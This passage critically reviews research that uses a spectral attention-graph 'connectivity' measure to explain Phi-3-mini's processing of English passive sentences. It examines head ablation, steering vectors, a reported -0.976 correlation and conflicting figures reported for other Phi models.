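Noël interprets low connectivity as broken routing. Qwen2.5-7B does not fit this view easily. Its connectivity is about 0.70 in other languages and about 0.12 on active English sentences, which is below Phi-3-mini's 0.14 on passives at layer 2. The paper calls this a fragmented way of processing English, but reports no test showing that Qwen understands English less well than other languages.

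Phi-4's connectivity on English is about 0.30, including on active sentences. For 30 Japanese sentences, Noël found a value of 0.78 in ordinary Japanese script, 0.25 in Latin letters and 0.25 in English translation. Since the meaning stayed the same, Noël concludes that connectivity in Phi-4 depends on how densely the tokeniser packs the text. This makes it harder to interpret connectivity as a sign of grammatical processing in Phi-3-mini.

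An experiment with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, provides similar evidence. For the sentence "The book was written by the man", this prompting reduced connectivity to about 0.02, while perplexity was very good. Noël argues that the written steps make internal connections unnecessary. A simpler reading is that performance can be good even when connectivity falls, at least when the prompt also changes.

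High connectivity values could come largely from attention to the first token. *What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) found star-like attention graphs in Llama 3.2, Mistral and Gemma, where typically 30 to 40% of each token's attention goes to a start marker, whatever the sentence means. In Qwen 2.5 and Phi-2, this attention is spread over several tokens. Llama and Mistral are also the models with stable English connectivity of 0.80 to 0.85 in Noël's results. The match is only suggestive, because Ruscio and colleagues built their graphs differently. Removing the first token and recalculating connectivity would show how much of the "healthy" value depends on it.

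Connectivity also doesn't record which words the links join, so swapping the labels of any two tokens leaves its value unchanged. "By" could switch from attending to "saved" to attending to "was" with little or no effect on the value. Connectivity doesn't measure what heads copy either. Punzo and colleagues found very similar attention maps for passives with different verbs, even though the predictions differed, and connectivity would probably miss such a difference.

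Dahlem and colleagues proved a more general limit, that a large class of spectral measures gives the same result if every link reverses direction. This matters less in a left-to-right model, where the mask already forces all attention to point backwards. For Phi-3-mini, reducing a whole table of weights to one number loses more information than ignoring direction does.

### Conflicting values for other Phi models

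The training explanation for the drop on passives assumes that Phi-2 had low English connectivity. The 2026 paper gives that connectivity as 0.20 to 0.30 in one passage, which describes English as fragmented, and as 0.94 in another, which labels it "Native Competence". If 0.94 is correct, Phi-2 already had the high connectivity that supposedly appeared with Phi-3, and the training explanation has to explain why Phi-2 didn't show the same drop.

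Reports on Phi-4 also conflict. The 2026 paper reports no drop on passives and describes the problem as solved. *Spectral Trust Framework* reports that Phi-4's connectivity falls to zero on passives with long and complex agents, which it calls a "Super Scar". Both could be true if connectivity drops only on passives with such agents. In that case, Phi-4's normal result on short sentences doesn't mean that its attention handles all passives in the same way.

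### Removing heads in layer 2

To find the source of the drop, Noël first removed layer 2 from Phi-3-mini. Connectivity on active sentences fell to about 0.14, the same level as on passive sentences. Noël then ranked the heads of layer 2 by how strongly small changes in their attention would affect connectivity. Heads 3, 19 and 31 ranked highest. Connectivity was 0.15 after removing the ten highest-ranked heads, compared with 0.20 after removing ten random heads.

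The ranking therefore identified heads that matter somewhat more than average for connectivity, which is what it selected them for. The test doesn't show that they have any particular role in passives. A more informative test would remove these heads and ask the model who saved whom in both active and passive sentences. If only the answers about passives got worse, the heads would have some role specific to passives.

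The meaning of the result also depends on which layer the researchers use to measure connectivity. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so removing one head's output can't change the others' attention weights. If the graph comes from layer 2, removal can lower connectivity only by deleting the head's own links. If it comes from a later layer, the result shows that later attention depends on layer 2's output.

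An earlier experiment gives little evidence that head 3 of layer 2 is essential on its own. Noël removed heads 0 to 3 from layer 2 in one run, and heads 0 to 7 from both layers 2 and 3 in another. Each run changed Phi-3-mini's early-layer measure by less than 0.01, though heads 19 and 31 stayed in place and could have made up for the loss.

Neither paper reports a prefix-matching score, so the name "induction heads" has no direct support here. A strict induction head would also have nothing to match in most of these sentences. Phi-3-mini's weights are public, so other researchers could run the standard test on heads 3, 19 and 31.

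### Adding an "active" vector

Noël also tried to restore connectivity by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model runs. The vector came from 50 pairs of sentences:

v = average of (layer-2 vector for the active − layer-2 vector for the passive)

new layer-2 vector = old layer-2 vector + αv

Each sentence's layer-2 vector is an average over its tokens, and α sets the strength. For Phi-3-mini the best α was 0.2. The table shows the results on 100 sentences:

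| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Improvement | Connectivity recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 38.41 | 34.75 | 10% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 113.02 | 90.93 | 20% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 130.98 | 95.93 | 27% | 1.3% |

Phi-3-mini's perplexity improved the least, and the model with the smallest change in connectivity improved the most. If lost connectivity were the main reason for high perplexity, Phi-3-mini should have improved the most. Noël proposes two mechanisms: the vector repairs broken routing in Phi-3-mini and strengthens processing that already worked in the other models. A single mechanism could also explain all three results, if the vector makes each model better at predicting the test sentences and changes connectivity as a side effect.

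Other steering results are less favourable. In a second set of measurements, perplexity improved by 6.8% in Phi-3-mini and by about 18 to 19% in Llama and Mistral. Across a wider group of models, steering worsened perplexity by 14% on average in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and improved it by only 1.5% in models that have.

The paper uses a test at layer 20 to argue that the fault lies in layer 2. Adding the same vector at layer 20 improved perplexity by only 2.08%, which Noël describes as 10.7 times less effective than adding it at layer 2. Phi-3-mini's 9.5% improvement at layer 2 is only 4.6 times as large, so the ratio must come from some other figure. A vector built from layer-2 activity may also not fit the vectors at layer 20. A stronger control would build a separate vector at each layer and compare each one with a random vector of the same length.

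Steering could lower perplexity while introducing a new error. The steering vector moves the model's internal state from passive towards active. If this made Phi-3-mini treat "The author was saved by the lawyer" more like an active sentence, the model might predict the words better but become more likely to name the author as the rescuer. Detecting this error would require asking the model about both participants.

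### The correlation of −0.976

To connect the drop to behaviour, Noël compared each language's change in connectivity with the change in how well Phi-3-mini predicts the sentence. The correlation was −0.976, which the paper describes as connectivity accounting for 95% of the variance in difficulty.

The correlation is calculated from ten languages, nine of which show almost no change in connectivity, so English largely determines the result. Even if the other nine showed no relationship, with changes in connectivity of around 0.02 and changes in difficulty of around 7% of the English one, adding English at −0.62 would still produce a correlation of about −0.97. The correlation without English would be more useful.

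Noël's 2025 paper gives the same correlation and confidence interval for Phi-3-mini, but a sample size of 20 instead of 10. The other two correlations and their intervals are also identical, even though the 2025 paper attributes one of them to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the 2026 paper attributes it to a 3-billion-parameter one. At least some of these labels must be wrong, or the later paper has reused the earlier results.

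Even the direction of the correlation is unclear. The 2025 text describes the measure of difficulty as a loss, where lower is better, and says that passives with a larger drop in connectivity were harder to predict. But the label on the results describes the change in the negative of that loss. If the label is correct, the correlation of −0.976 would mean that English passives were easier for Phi-3-mini to predict. This is possible, because long passives contain predictable words such as "by" and "the", which can lower the average loss per token.

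Whether the sign is positive or negative, prediction error is a poor substitute for accuracy on roles. A model can predict passives less well because they are less common in text, yet still identify who acted. Neither of Noël's papers measures how often Phi-3-mini identifies the right agent or patient. A simple first test would be to ask the model about both participants in reversible passives, then compare connectivity between the sentences it gets right and those it gets wrong. If connectivity is equally low in both groups, the drop can't explain the errors.

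### Later uses of the method

Other work has applied these graph measures to different problems. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* uses them to look for invented or incorrect calls to software tools. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) adapts Noël's measures to study how models continue sequences of numbers and calls its version of connectivity normalised. Neither repeats the experiment on passives, and no independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The repeated finding in Phi-3-mini comes from two papers by the same author, which use similar sentences and closely related methods.
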